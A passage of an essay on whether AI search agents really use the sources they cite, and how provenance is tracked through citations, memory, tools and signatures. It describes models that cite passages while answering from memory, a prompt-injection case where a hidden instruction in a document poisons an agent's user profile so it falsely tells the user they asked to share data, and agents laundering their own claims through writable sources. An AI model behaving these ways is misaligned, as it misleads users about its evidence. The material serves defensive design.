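These rates depend heavily on how the passage is edited. When the researchers moved a date by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases. When they moved it by 120 to 200 years, the figure was 16.3%, though a model may be right to reject an absurd date. An early version of the test left the passages' titles unedited, so a model could read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". With date shifts of 18 to 40 years, fixing this cut the same model's rate from 18.7%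 to 8.2%.

Abbas and colleagues argue that checking whether a passage supports a claim can't detect unfaithful citations, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. The argument is sound for ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree, so a judge would find the claim supported. In their experiment, automatic judges of support did no better than chance at identifying claims from memory, but this mainly reflects how badly the judges handled changed numbers. The passages had been edited and contradicted those claims, so a good judge should have caught them.

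The researchers also tried to detect claims made from memory without asking the question again, by comparing the probability the model assigned to the number with and without the passages. At best, 45% of the resulting flags were right. The method detects whether a model can produce a value from memory, which doesn't show that it did. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of those cases. So an auditor can't conclude that a citation is unfaithful just because the model could have answered without the source.

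Larger search agents also draw on memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that the model MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in a web-search benchmark within four attempts, without searching. When agents did search, more than half of their queries started from ideas that first appeared in their own reasoning. Searching from a hunch isn't necessarily unfaithful, since a page can still change the answer. When the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer, MiniMax's score fell to 8.0%, far below its score without search. The remaining pages had apparently led it away from answers it could have given from memory.

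### Evidence from inside a model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of a model that decide whether to cite. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For example, the model had to name the capital of Uganda with the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They then copied intermediate results of the model's computation from one run into the other. After each copy, they measured whether the model had become more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

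They found that many components contribute to the decision. Early in the computation, the model marks a name that appears in both the document and the question, in this example "Uganda". Later components use this match to make a citation more likely. Disrupting one component removed over 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10–30%.

If the model cited the document because it had found the answer there, its internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", should have strongly influenced the decision to cite, but it was not among the strongest influences. van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide whether to cite by a shortcut that runs alongside answering. Consistent with this, strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. The shortcut could also explain the Ledger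 case, since the cartoon summary and the question both mention Batman and the Joker, though that case involved a different model.

The idea of two separate processes is still a hypothesis, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers. They also studied a single small model, mostly with one document at a time.

### Retrieved, cited and influential documents

An agent may retrieve ten documents, cite two and draw on others that it doesn't mention. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, look for such cases by removing one document at a time and generating the answer again. They score each document's influence as

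influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the set of citations)

where each change runs from 0 to 1. They then combine this score with whether the model cited the document. In their one worked example, a model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Its ten documents fell into four groups:

| | High influence | Low influence |
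|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used: 1 | "Hallucinated citation": 1 |
| Not cited | Uncited but influential: 7 | Low influence: 1 |

Both citations were the ones the benchmark expected, so an ordinary citation check would have found nothing wrong. But the average influence score was 0.97, so removing almost any document changed nearly all the answer's wording. The score doesn't show whether the answer's meaning changed too, so the seven uncited documents may not have supplied any facts.

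Faizan and Alharthi also ran their system on 7,405 questions, but with the influence test switched off to save computing time. In that run, 53.53% of the answers were correct, and the cited titles matched the expected ones with an average score of 71.55%. Neither figure measures whether the model used its sources.

Removing documents also works badly when several contain the same fact. If the register, the tourism page and the historian's blog all give 1928, the agent can lose any one of them and still answer 1928. The register would then score as uninfluential even if the agent had read the year there.

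### Whether faithfulness matters for truth

Philosophers distinguish having good grounds for a belief from holding it because of those grounds. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri imagines two jurors who hear the same strong evidence against a defendant. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of the evidence, and Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Both are right, but only Miss Knowit knows that he is guilty. An agent that cites the register but answers from memory is like Miss Not.

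The link between a belief and the reason someone holds it is called the basing relation, and some accounts of it closely resemble what the experiments test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes Kevin McCain's view that, roughly, a reason causes a belief if changing the reason would change the belief. Abbas and colleagues test much the same thing by editing passages. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes another account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the believer would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing that reason, and removing documents tests for that tendency.

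Some philosophers doubt that a justified belief must be based on the believer's good reasons for it. Silva challenges this requirement in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* Keith Lehrer gave the example of a superstitious lawyer who believes a client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. The lawyer later finds a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence, but still believes it only because of faith in the cards. Lehrer thought the lawyer could still know that the client was innocent. Goldman found this unconvincing if the belief came solely from the cards.

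A jury that heard the sound argument would have good grounds to acquit, whoever is right about the lawyer. A reader who opens the register is in the same position, because the entry's reliability depends on the clerk's work, whether or not the agent used the entry. This is the best argument for accepting any passage that supports the claim.

It doesn't help a reader who never opens the page. That reader assumes the answer came from the cited register, and so trusts a memory of unknown origin as much as the register itself.

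Even a reader who opens the cited page may see a one-sided selection. Suppose different pages date the bridge to 1927, 1928 and 1931. An agent that remembers any one of these years and searches for a page that agrees will find one, so finding it is almost no evidence for that year (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The register entry itself still counts as evidence, but the reader never learns that other pages give different years.

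Unfaithful citations also make errors harder to correct. If the county changes its entry to 1931, an agent that relied on the register will change its answer, but one that relied on memory may keep answering 1928 and cite the tourism page instead. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, models kept their original answers even after the researchers had changed every passage. Those remembered answers were generally right and the edited passages were wrong, but a model that did the same with a false memory would keep its wrong answer even when given a correct page.

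A faithful agent, however, repeats its sources' mistakes. When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that the phone came out on June 29, 1967, with two citations. It could repeat a false date from a planted source in the same way. An agent can also use a good source badly. Turri describes another juror who relies on the trial evidence only because tea leaves told her it was strong. An agent might likewise take 1928 from the register because that was the first four-digit number on the page. The register would have influenced the answer, but the same method could pick out an inventory number next time.

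The largest Qwen model in these experiments, with 14 billion parameters, gave the most useful response. In about a quarter of cases, it reported the value from the passages, mentioned the value it remembered, and said the source seemed wrong. An operator can ask an agent to do this whenever its memory and its sources disagree, so that the user gets both the sourced claim and a reason to check it.

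To test whether an agent used its sources for the bridge, an auditor can save the pages it read and change 1928 to 1931 everywhere, including in titles and search snippets. The auditor should run the agent several times on both the original and the edited pages. If the agent answers 1928 from the original pages and 1931 from the edited ones, it is using the pages. Changing the date only in the register may then show whether the agent relies on that page, although an agent that weighs all three pages might reasonably give the date on the other two.

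## Tracing a claim to its origin and counting independent sources

Suppose the county changes its register to 1931 while the tourism page and the historian's blog still give 1928. Whether an agent should side with the two pages depends on where their writers got the date. If each writer researched it separately, the agent has two pieces of evidence for 1928. If both copied the old register entry, they are repeating a mistake the county has since corrected. *Dependent sources* share an origin in this way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sources.

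### The arithmetic of copies

When sources report independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Take three sources like the local historian, who reports a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, a ratio of 4. Starting from even odds, three such reports give

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

or odds of 64 to 1, about 98%. Now suppose two of the three simply copy the first. They would repeat its claim whether or not it was true, so each copy has a ratio of 1:

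4 × 1 × 1 = 4

The odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, as if the agent had found only one page.

Many writers copy some of the time. Suppose a second writer copies the historian half the time and otherwise does separate research, with the same error rates. Once the historian has reported a claim, the second writer repeats it with these probabilities:

if the claim is true: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

if the claim is false: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

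The ratio for the two reports together is therefore

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.72 ÷ 0.12 = 6

which gives 6 to 1, about 86%. The second report multiplied the odds by only 1.5. It would take seven of these part-time copiers to add as much as two independent sources, even if each decided separately when to copy.

The answer also depends on how often the sources report. Sources that report 40% of true claims and 10% of false ones also have a ratio of 4. But if copying again happens half the time, two such sources reporting the same claim give only about 5.1 to 1, because copying accounts for more of their agreement.

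A copy can still add evidence if the copier checks the claim first. Suppose a newspaper phones the county archive before reprinting the historian's dates, and the call exposes half of the false ones. The newspaper then prints every true date but only half of the false ones, so its report doubles the odds that a printed date is true, to 8 to 1, or 89%. An auditor who finds a copy should ask how likely the copier would have been to repeat the claim if it had been false.

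### The inventor of the toaster

In *circular citation*, a publication repeats an unsupported claim from a page, and the page then cites that publication as proof. BBC's *Alan MacMasters* traces one case to a university lecture on 6 February 2012. The lecturer warned students against using Wikipedia and mentioned a friend who had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alex edited the article to say that Alan MacMasters, the friend sitting next to him, had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893.

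The Daily Mirror soon included MacMasters' toaster in a list of British inventions. A year after the first edit, Alex wrote a full Wikipedia biography of MacMasters, illustrated with a photograph of himself that he had edited to look Victorian. Alex kept adding achievements, including work on the lighting of the London Underground. When the media repeated his fabrications, he cited their reports in the article. More than a dozen books eventually named MacMasters as the toaster's inventor, and a Scottish primary school held a day of activities in his memory.

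Anyone who opened those reports would have found Alex's claims in them, so the citations could pass the "according to" test. The hoax was exposed in July 2022, after a 15-year-old named Adam thought the picture looked edited and wrote about it on Reddit. The post reached Wikipedia's editors, who nominated the article for deletion within a day.

Alex didn't know who invented the toaster and would have written the same thing whatever the truth was. His edit therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, as did every book that copied it without checking, so even a dozen such books don't change the odds that the claim is true.

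### How a medical claim gained authority

A claim can also gain unearned support without a hoaxer. Many researchers believed that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up abnormally in the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and damages them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) collected all 242 English-language PubMed papers that addressed this belief and mapped the 675 citations they made to one another about it.

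Four papers with supportive experimental data had become authorities in this network. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. In all four, the laboratory's tests could not properly distinguish β amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. Counting the papers as four independent sources would therefore overstate the evidence.

Six other papers contained data that weakened or refuted the claim. Three of them, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total. The researchers found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, though a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four papers that supported the claim received 94% of the 214 citations to all ten papers.

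Most of the later growth came from papers with no data on the question, a pattern Greenberg calls *amplification*. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while supportive citation paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. A citation path is any chain of citations from one paper to another. If A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A through B to C. The number of paths can therefore grow rapidly without any new experiments. Of all the paths, 95% ran through four review articles by one research group.

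Papers also stated the claim with more certainty as it spread. One paper suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it while stating as fact that they come before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations for this point about timing led to papers that didn't address it. Three papers also cited a small study as confirming the main claim, although it had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Over ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

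A reader who opened each cited paper would find these misquotations but could still miss the neglected critical data, because a paper can quote a supportive study accurately and leave out the critical ones. To measure the effect of that neglect, Greenberg simulated a network in which papers making the claim also cited the critical data available to them. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities too. He did not test the claim itself by experiment, so his study shows only that the citations made the claim look better established than the data justified.

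Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, used the same approach on two popular figures: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. They mapped 3,693 documents. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the figures contained original data. Some 60–80% of citation paths ended in a document that either gave the figure without a source or didn't contain it. For the 40% figure, the earliest original source they found was a forecast of how much of the world's *grain* would need irrigation in 2000.

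Puy and colleagues then recalculated the shares from the available data. Irrigation's share of wheat and maize came out between 18% and 50%, and its share of water withdrawals between 45% and 90%. Both popular figures fall within these ranges, so poor sourcing had not made them false, but it had hidden how uncertain they were.

### Chains of named narrators

Muslim scholars faced similar problems with hadith, reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words. After he died in 632, people passed these reports on through lengthening chains of narrators. Some narrators made mistakes and others invented reports. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) describes the methods that scholars formalised between roughly the 8th and 13th centuries to decide which reports to accept.

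Each report had to come with its *isnād*, the full list of people who had passed it on. Scholars kept biographical records of these narrators and graded them for both integrity and precision, since an honest person may have a poor memory. They revised the grades as they found new evidence, and could rate a narrator reliable for one teacher's material and weak for another's. If a narrator was missing from the list, the whole report received a lower grade, and a single weak narrator limited how high the grade could be.

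Scholars could raise a report's grade when independent chains supported it. They also checked whether several seemingly separate chains passed through the same narrator, and if so, gave their agreement less weight. The narrators after the shared one count as copiers in the arithmetic above.

A forger could defeat the grading by attaching a chain of respected names to an invented saying. Each name would deserve its high grade, but the forger's own name would not be listed. Scholars therefore had reason to examine the content, the *matn*, separately. They could reject a report that contradicted what they took to be established, even if its chain was flawless.

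Some modern historians, including Joseph Schacht, doubt that the traditional methods reliably separated authentic reports from later ones. Harald Motzki compared the chains of narrators with the wording of different versions of a report. If the chains are genuine, versions that share a narrator should tend to share wording that other versions lack. A forger would have to fake that pattern as well as the names in the chain.

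### Grading software as narrators

Raja adapts these rules to systems in which several AI agents build a shared store of knowledge. The narrators are now websites, text scrapers, people and particular versions of models. Each claim has a list of every narrator that handled it, and the system grades each narrator separately for each subject. A new version of a model starts without a grade.

The system grades a claim's chain of narrators by its weakest narrator. A separate check compares the claim's content with what the store already contains and returns "consistent", "contradiction" or "unverifiable". The grade and the result of this check determine whether the system gives the claim to users, sends it to a human reviewer or quarantines it. In one example, a textbook's formula for a photon's momentum conflicts with a stored page that gives momentum as mass times velocity. The system holds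 back the new claim until a reviewer notes that each formula is right in its own domain.

The weakest-link rule overestimates the reliability of long chains because errors accumulate. If each of four steps preserves a claim correctly 95% of the time and the steps fail independently, the claim survives all four only about 81% of the time, not the 95% the rule would give.

To test the system, Raja extracted 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and corrupted some, for example by swapping digits or dropping a "not". The claims passed through simulated software steps with fault rates of 1%, 2%, 15% and 18%. Using audits alone, the system gave the first three steps grades that fit their fault rates, but it never graded the step with the 18% rate. Raja says too few of that step's claims reached the audit. This is hard to reconcile with the paper, where Raja also reports assigning the steps uniformly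 at random.

The system quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected narrator, and none of the claims it released was corrupted. But it released at most 4.8% of claims in the main comparison, because its content check relied on overlapping words and returned "unverifiable" for most real prose. Raja could not compare it fairly with a system that answers more often.

In a further test, of independent agreement, the software treated two chains as independent if they had different narrators, model families and original sources. It upgraded the claim in all 603 matching pairs of Wikipedia sentences it evaluated, most of which paired the English edition with the Simple English one. Raja points out that editors often write Simple English articles by simplifying the English ones, so some of this agreement was probably copying. The software also upgraded all 104 pairs from two physics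 textbooks by different authors, which are a better case for independence, but Raja did not check whether it would refuse to upgrade textbook pairs when it should. The software would also upgrade a claim if two separate authors repeated the same widely accepted mistake.

### Signs of copying

Shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared truths. Suppose two websites list opening years for the county's bridges, and each site is right 80% of the time. When a site is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of ten wrong years. If one site copies everything from the other, they always agree. For any one bridge, we can divide the probability of what we see under copying by its probability under independence:

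same correct year: 0.8 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8) = 1.25

same wrong year: 0.2 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 50

One shared mistake is therefore stronger evidence of copying than seventeen shared correct dates. An auditor needs to know the right answer for at least some entries to use this test, though a shared unusual misspelling can also be evidence of copying.

The test is weaker when a mistake is easy to make. If nine in ten wrong dates come from confusing the year of a bridge's contract with the year it opened, two careful writers could both make that mistake. The ratio for sharing the contract year is then less than 6.

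Dates can show who copied whom. *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (Mayer, 2014) quotes The New Yorker's account of a student who made up the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to Wikipedia in July 2008. British newspapers and a University of Chicago book later used the name, and Wikipedia came to cite a 2010 Telegraph article for it. A Google search found no use of the phrase before the student's edit.

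Mayer had earlier helped remove a Wikipedia article about an invented "revolution" in evolutionary biology. Some editors were sure they had seen the term elsewhere, but every use they could find came from Wikipedia. A language model's memory is no better a check, since the model may have trained on the same copies, and another model may repeat the error.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that no method can always tell from text alone which records share an origin if the same text could have come from different origins. For example, three pages that give the date as "opened 1928" look the same whether their writers relied on separate records or on one another. An auditor then needs outside evidence, such as archived versions of the pages or a reply from the writers.

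### How models treat repetition

If an agent doesn't trace its sources, its model can give a claim extra weight just because it is repeated. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products. Most of the models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's information was enough to reverse such preferences. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

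Liu and colleagues found that the way software divides a text into records can change how strongly a model prefers the answer the text supports. They took 160 words supporting one answer from a single document and gave them to four small open models, either as one record or as four records of 40 words. The words and their order were the same, but splitting them raised the models' preference for that answer by 10–33 percentage points. When the words came from four distinct sources, merging them into one record lowered the preference by 9–32 points. Splitting still raised the preference when the researchers also matched the number of slots, the headings and the total length.

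A system that splits one long article into passages may count it as several sources, while a system that merges separate reports may miss real agreement between them. Liu and colleagues propose grouping records by origin before the model reads them, removing repeats within each group and limiting how much each group can contribute. Someone else must supply the groups for their method. The models in both studies are smaller or older than those in leading search agents at the end of 2026, so those agents may respond differently.

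Removing exact copies is cheap, and *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports no measurable loss of output quality from doing so. Such copies are common because sites mirror encyclopedias and syndicate news, and because search software often fetches the same passage by several routes. Exact matching misses paraphrases, however. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) compared sets of up to five documents: identical copies, reworded copies, or documents from different genres. According to Liu and colleagues, copies and paraphrases improved correctness little, while diverse documents improved it a great deal. An operator therefore loses little by replacing the fourth version of a press release with a different kind of source. (Deliberate duplication, where someone publishes many copies to sway an agent, needs further defences.)

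### A tracing procedure

An agent or auditor can trace a claim in six steps:

1. Write out the exact claim and list the pages that make it, with their dates and any sources they name.
2. Follow each citation to its end. Puy and colleagues' categories are useful here: the last document may contain original data, give the claim without a source, not contain the claim, or be inaccessible.
3. Where a page names no source, search for its distinctive phrases and mistakes, and look for earlier versions in web archives.
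4. Group the pages that share an origin for this claim. Two articles may depend on each other for a bridge's date but not for its length. If the grouping is uncertain, work out the odds both ways.
5. Look for evidence against the claim, including original records that nobody cites. A reader who only followed citations about β amyloid would mostly have reached the four supportive papers.
6. Report the number of separate origins, and say where each trail ended.

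Tracing can stop at a record made by someone who observed or measured the thing directly, and the agent then has to judge how reliable that person is. It can also stop when learning more would not change what the user does. Suppose the user needs to be 95% sure, which means odds of 19 to 1. Starting from even odds, two independent sources with a likelihood ratio of 4 each give 16 to 1, just short of that, and a third gives 64 to 1. An agent with three such pages should therefore check whether they are independent before it stops. If it has one more clearly independent source than it needs, it can leave a doubtful page untraced.

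If every trail ends without evidence, the agent should say so and treat the claim as unsupported, not as false.

In the bridge example, suppose the blog misspells the contractor's name exactly as the register does, and an archived copy of the tourism page credits the blog. The three pages then have one origin. The register entry gives a file number, and the county's scan of that file contains a building contract from 1928 but no record of the opening. Having found that 1928 is the year of the contract, the agent can stop tracing it and should use its remaining searches to look for records of the opening.

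## Keeping the record of origin through tools, memory and signatures

An agent that has traced 1928 to a building contract can still lose track of that source. Agents summarise pages to save space, store notes for later sessions and hand work to other agents. Each step tends to pass on the claim but drop the details of its source.

### One claim, five steps

Suppose an agent reads a tourism page that cites a local historian's blog for the bridge's date. The agent summarises the page, and its software stores a short note from the summary. Later the agent passes the note to a second agent that specialises in local history. A week later the first agent calls the specialist as a tool to ask for the date.

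| Step | Text at this step | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Page | "The old bridge probably opened in 1928, according to a local historian's blog." | The blog's own source, which the page never gave |
| Summary | "The bridge opened in 1928 (tourism page)." | "Probably", and the blog |
| Memory | "The old bridge opened in 1928." | The page's address and the day the agent read it |
| Message to the second agent | "Known facts: the old bridge opened in 1928." | The fact that the first agent took this from an old note |
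| Tool result | "Opening year: 1928" | Any sign that a language model wrote the answer |

The last line looks just like a reply from the county register. The first agent may count it as a second source, although it is the agent's own note repeated back to it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do. It recommends that every memory record include its source type, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced it (such as summarising), a confidence level and a change history. All the memory systems it reviews keep at least some information about how records are written and retrieved, but none fully handles conflicts between records or checks records against evidence.

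Even a complete record contains information of varying quality. Software can log that the agent opened the tourism page. A person or model then judges whether the page supports the claim. The agent may also report that it relied on the page, but Wang and colleagues rank such self-reports as the weakest kind of link.

### Semantic laundering

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that common agent designs make this kind of loss look like a gain. In *semantic laundering*, a weakly supported claim passes through an interface that the system trusts and comes out with a high status, though nobody has added any evidence. They define the *warrant* of a claim P as

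warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

where O is the set of observations behind the claim and I is the set of inference rules that lead from those observations to it. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation. In the bridge example, O contains one hedged sentence from a tourism page at the start and nothing more at the end.

They sort tools into three classes:

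- An *observer* reads the state of something outside the agent, as a sensor or database query does. Its results can count as observations.
- A *computation* transforms existing observations by a fixed procedure, such as sorting or filtering. Its results can count too.
- A *generator* produces new statements, as a language model does. Its results can't count as observations.

According to Romanchuk and Bondar, common frameworks don't record which class a tool belongs to. A developer can wrap a language model in a tool called "risk_assessor", and when the model returns "High risk", the software records the reply as it would a thermometer reading.

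From this they derive what they call the theorem of inevitable self-licensing. It assumes that a system treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable statements, that it accepts every tool result as an observation, and that statements from models can influence whether it asserts a claim, qualifies it or refuses to make it. The proof sketch then goes as follows:

1. The agent generates a claim, p₁, such as "The bridge opened in 1928."
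2. It calls a tool that passes p₁ to a second model, which returns p₂, "Yes, 1928 is correct."
3. The system accepts p₂ as an observation, because it came from a tool.
4. The system uses p₂ to decide the status of p₁.
5. But p₂ is the same type of statement as p₁ and came from the same kind of process, so model output has vouched for model output.

They conclude that circular justification is unavoidable in such a system, even with a more capable second model. They extend the conclusion to language models that judge other models' answers. The theorem doesn't cover systems that label each tool with its class and keep generators' results out of the observations.

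### Does a second model add anything?

The proof shows a bookkeeping error, but step 5 doesn't show that the reasoning is circular. Two statements of the same type can rest on different evidence. For example, two witnesses in a trial both give testimony, and the second can corroborate the first.

The likelihood ratio separates the cases. Suppose the odds that the bridge opened in 1928 stand at 4 to 1 after the first agent's answer. A second copy of the same model, reading the same notes, might agree 95% of the time whether or not the answer is right. Its ratio is 1, and the odds don't move. Now suppose the second model trained on scanned state newspapers that the first never saw. If it agrees with 80% of the first agent's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its ratio is 2 and the odds rise to 8 to 1. (These figures are invented.)

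Romanchuk and Bondar would give the newspaper-trained model no credit, because they hold that a claim's standing depends only on observations and accepted rules, however good the component that generated it. The theorem's conclusion depends largely on that definition, so someone who treats a model's output like a thermometer reading, as evidence to the extent that it is reliable, can reject both. A judge model that reads the cited page also has evidence that the answering model may have ignored, and auditors can compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts.

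The strict definition has a practical advantage, though. An operator seldom knows the 80% and 40%, and nobody can open the newspaper that a model read in training. If the second model searches the newspaper archive and returns the article, the article counts as a new observation even under the strict definition. An operator should therefore have agents pass one another their evidence along with their verdicts.

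The observer class has the opposite problem, because it allows too much trust in databases. A database query returns what a person or program put into the database, but Romanchuk and Bondar write that it "returns actual external world state". An agent that queries the county register observes that the entry gives 1928, and still has to infer the opening date from what the clerk recorded.

The British Post Office made this mistake with Horizon, its branch accounting system. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) recounts that the Post Office prosecuted branch workers between 2000 and 2013, using Horizon's data as proof that money was really missing. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that around 1,000 sub-postmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015 on such data, which wrongly suggested financial wrongdoing. The inquiry found that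 executives knew, or should have known, that the system was unreliable.

Labelling tools by class is still worthwhile because the label indicates what to check next. An auditor should ask for the evidence behind the statement if the tool is a generator, or how the data got there if it is an observer.

### Memory records with types

He and Yu apply a similar idea to an agent's memory of itself and its user by giving every stored record a role. Some roles cover events that a device captured or reports that an authenticated person made. Others cover conclusions and interpretations, which must list the records they depend on. A third group covers model memory, unverified web text and guesses.

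Software may create new records from old ones, but it can't classify a record as an observed event or an authenticated report if that record depends on unverified material. It can promote model memory to a hypothesis, but no further. If a policy requires two independent sources, the software traces each record back to its original sources and doesn't count two records as independent if they share one.

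In their example, an untrusted document contains a hidden instruction with the claim that the user likes to share data publicly. A model summarises the document into the user's profile. In a later session, the agent reads the entry and tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." Under the typed rules, the entry would still depend on an unverified document, so the agent could not present it as something the user had said.

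A second check runs just before the agent answers. It breaks the draft into claims, looks up each one and marks it as supported, unknown or unavailable. It can also flag a claim as out of date, in conflict with another record or off limits to this user. The software then releases, qualifies or blocks the claim.

He and Yu wrote 24 test cases. Nineteen offered a chance to release an unsafe claim, and the other five contained a properly supported claim.

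| Rule for releasing claims | Unsafe claims released without qualification | Supported claims released |
|---|---|---|
| Treat model memory and retrieved text as fact | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check the label on the source | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Typed records with a check before release | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

Source labels did so badly because most of the unsafe cases depended on something a label doesn't record, such as several records coming from the same root, a permission having expired, or the user having since corrected a preference. The typed system blocked 17 of the unsafe claims and answered the other two by disclosing a conflict.

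These results confirm that the program follows its own rules. He and Yu chose the cases and the correct decisions, and they gave the program claims in a structured form. They did not test a language model or search system. With ordinary prose, the program would first have to find the claims. He and Yu concede that it could miss a claim that a sentence assumes rather than states, as in "Since you prefer public sharing, I have posted the file."

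### What a signature certifies

Typed records help only if nobody can change them undetected, and cryptographic signatures make changes detectable. A *cryptographic hash* is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. To sign the file, someone uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the file hasn't changed since.

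A certificate links the key to a name, so a reader who relies on a signature also trusts whoever issued the certificate and trusts the signer to have kept the key secret. Neither the certificate nor the signature shows whether the signer checked the facts. Fujitsu's *Horizon Online Data Integrity for Post Office Ltd* describes a version of the accounting system that digitally signed transaction data at the branch counter. Such a signature can expose a change made after signing, but not an error that was already in the data.

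The best-known signing scheme for media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. In C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a camera or editing program attaches *assertions* to a file, which might cover the device, the edits and any use of AI. The camera or program lists these in a *claim*, with hashes that tie them to the file, and signs the claim. Trust in the result depends on who signed it. The December 2025 version of the standard extended embedded credentials to plain text files, so a publisher could in principle sign the pages that agents read.

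According to C2PA's introduction to its standard, valid credentials show that the provenance information is well formed and hasn't been tampered with, and that the signer is on a known list of trusted signers. They don't show whether the information is "true", and provenance alone can't show that a picture or document is accurate. Anyone can also strip the credentials from a file, and many honest publishers never add them. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials.

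### A signed picture of a pug

In August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Nikon presented the function as a way to confirm that images are authentic. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack got his camera to sign his own AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the file passed validation because the key was genuine and nobody had altered the file after the camera signed it. But the record was false, since it presented an AI-generated picture as a photograph taken with the camera.

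Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued for it, so genuine photographs from those weeks lost their credentials too. The pug image could still pass validation, because the available tools checked for revoked certificates only if the user told them to. When Horshack forced that check, his images failed. He thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one widely available tool to make the check automatic.

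### Signed logs of tool calls

Bondar (2026), in *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)*, proposes a comparable scheme for the data that agents fetch. A source signs each reply it gives to an agent:

signature = Sign(source's private key, H(query, reply, time, nonce, agent))

H is a hash, and the nonce is a random number that the agent uses once, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one. Software between the agent and the source verifies the signature and the source's certificate, then adds the exchange to a log. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

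hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 41. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so Bondar recommends regularly publishing the latest hash somewhere outside that person's control.

With such a log, an operator can't change 1928 to 1931 after a complaint without leaving a trace. The county can't easily deny having supplied 1928, and a user can see whether the mistake began with the register or the agent. Wang and colleagues found no report of signing or other tamper protection in the descriptions of the logging and provenance systems they reviewed. Without such protection, a reader has to trust whoever holds the log.

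In the proposal, a root authority certifies other authorities for fields such as health or law, which then audit and certify individual sources. Bondar compares these authorities to the ones that certify websites' identities without evaluating their pages. The scheme certifies sources but not their content, and wrong data from a registered source is explicitly out of scope. The proposal was an individual Internet-Draft, a working document for internet standards, and it expired in September 2026.

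The scheme can also launder an agent's claims if the agent can write to a registered source. For example, the agent could write "opened 1928" to the database, query it later and receive its own claim with a valid signature. An automated check of a formal model found this loop in three steps when agents could write to sources, and found no such loop when they couldn't. Bondar therefore recommends giving agents read-only access or, failing that, giving no weight to data the same agent wrote.

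A more doubtful rule is that a reply without a valid certificate provides no support for a claim. This would exclude the historian's blog and the recorded interview with the woman who cut the ribbon, although both are evidence. An operator can use the signed log without adopting this rule.

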